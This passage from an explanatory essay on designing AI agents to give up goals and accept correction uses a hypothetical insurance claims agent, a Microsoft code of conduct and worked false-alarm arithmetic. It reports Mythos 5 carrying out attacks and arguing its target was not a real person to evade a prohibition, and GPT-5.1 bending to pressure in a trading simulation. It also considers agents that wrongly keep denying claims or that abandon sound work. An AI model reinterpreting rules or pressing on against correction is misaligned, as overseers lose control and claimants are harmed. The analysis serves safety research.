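If the agent has adopted the goal, its instructions should specify when to give the goal up and state that doing so matters more than finishing. For the claims agent, they could require it to stop and report if it finds that earlier decisions were wrong, even if the queue is unfinished.

A direct prohibition stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks, but clearer wording helped only some of the trading agents. If a stopping rule fails, the insurer should check whether the agent recognised that the rule applied. Mythos 5 often argued that its target wasn't a real person, and an agent with the goal of finishing might similarly argue that its earlier denials weren't really wrong. A condition that the agent can't easily reinterpret, such as an automatic check of the dates, would be safer.

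Microsoft proposes to build a ranking of this kind into its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company released a 37-page draft on September 14 to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the code, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

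This would forbid what Mythos 5 did in July. It would help less with the claims agent, which isn't evading any rule and hasn't been ordered to stop. Human control helps only when a human knows something is wrong, so the agent also needs to be required to report its mistakes.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge it by. If models trained on it stop when told, they may have goals that depend on human approval, or they may simply obey the latest order. An experimenter could tell the two apart by giving no order to stop and instead leaving a memo among the claims agent's files showing that the company had cancelled the queue. An agent whose goal depends on what the company wants should stop and ask, while one that only obeys orders would carry on.

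### If every remedy works

Suppose the insurer tests each remedy separately, and the share of runs in which the agent wrongly denies the seventh claim falls from 60% to 20% with a summary, 25% with a description of an honest assistant and 15% with a stopping rule. All three additions imply that the earlier decisions may be wrong, so the insurer should also test a plain sentence warning of this. If that sentence alone lowers the rate to 22%, the agent mainly needed a reason to check, and the results provide little evidence about character or goals.

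Testing the agent on other work would be more informative. The insurer could give it a history of wrongly rejected repair bills, without a new summary. An agent that had only needed a cleaner history should make mistakes again. An agent with a more honest character should correct the rejections, as should one with a stopping rule that covers all kinds of decisions, not just late claims.

### Sound work abandoned

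An agent that stops easily will sometimes stop for no good reason. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 tasks ought to be stopped, and that the agent stops 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It will make

0.9 × 50 = 45 correct stops,
0.1 × 950 = 95 mistaken ones.

About two-thirds of the safeguard's stops would then interrupt sound work, and users might switch it off. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 2% would leave 19 mistaken stops. Training should therefore include pairs of nearly identical tasks, one the agent should abandon and one it should finish, because an agent trained only on tasks that go wrong could learn to give up whenever a task gets hard.

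Stopping also has to be reversible where possible. A false alarm delays work by only a few minutes if the claims agent pauses the queue and asks a supervisor about the clause, but it could be expensive if the agent reopens and pays every closed claim.

### Resisting drift and accepting correction

Developers want agents to ignore pressure to abandon their goals but change course when someone corrects them. Both reach the agent as text, so training it to ignore emails from unhappy stakeholders could make it ignore a supervisor who has found a real mistake. Training it to accept every correction would let any customer rewrite the policy.

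GPT-5.1 did both in the trading simulation. Ranking sources helps here because the company can change the agent's goal and a customer can't.

But a ranking of sources shouldn't decide questions of fact. Suppose the customer with the slow leak writes that the thirty days run from discovery, and quotes the clause. The customer has no authority over the agent and an obvious interest in the answer, but is right. The agent should look up the clause and accept the customer's reading. It should do the same if the supervisor has told it to keep denying late claims, because the supervisor may have misread the clause in the same way. In that case, the agent should tell the supervisor what it found before issuing the decision.
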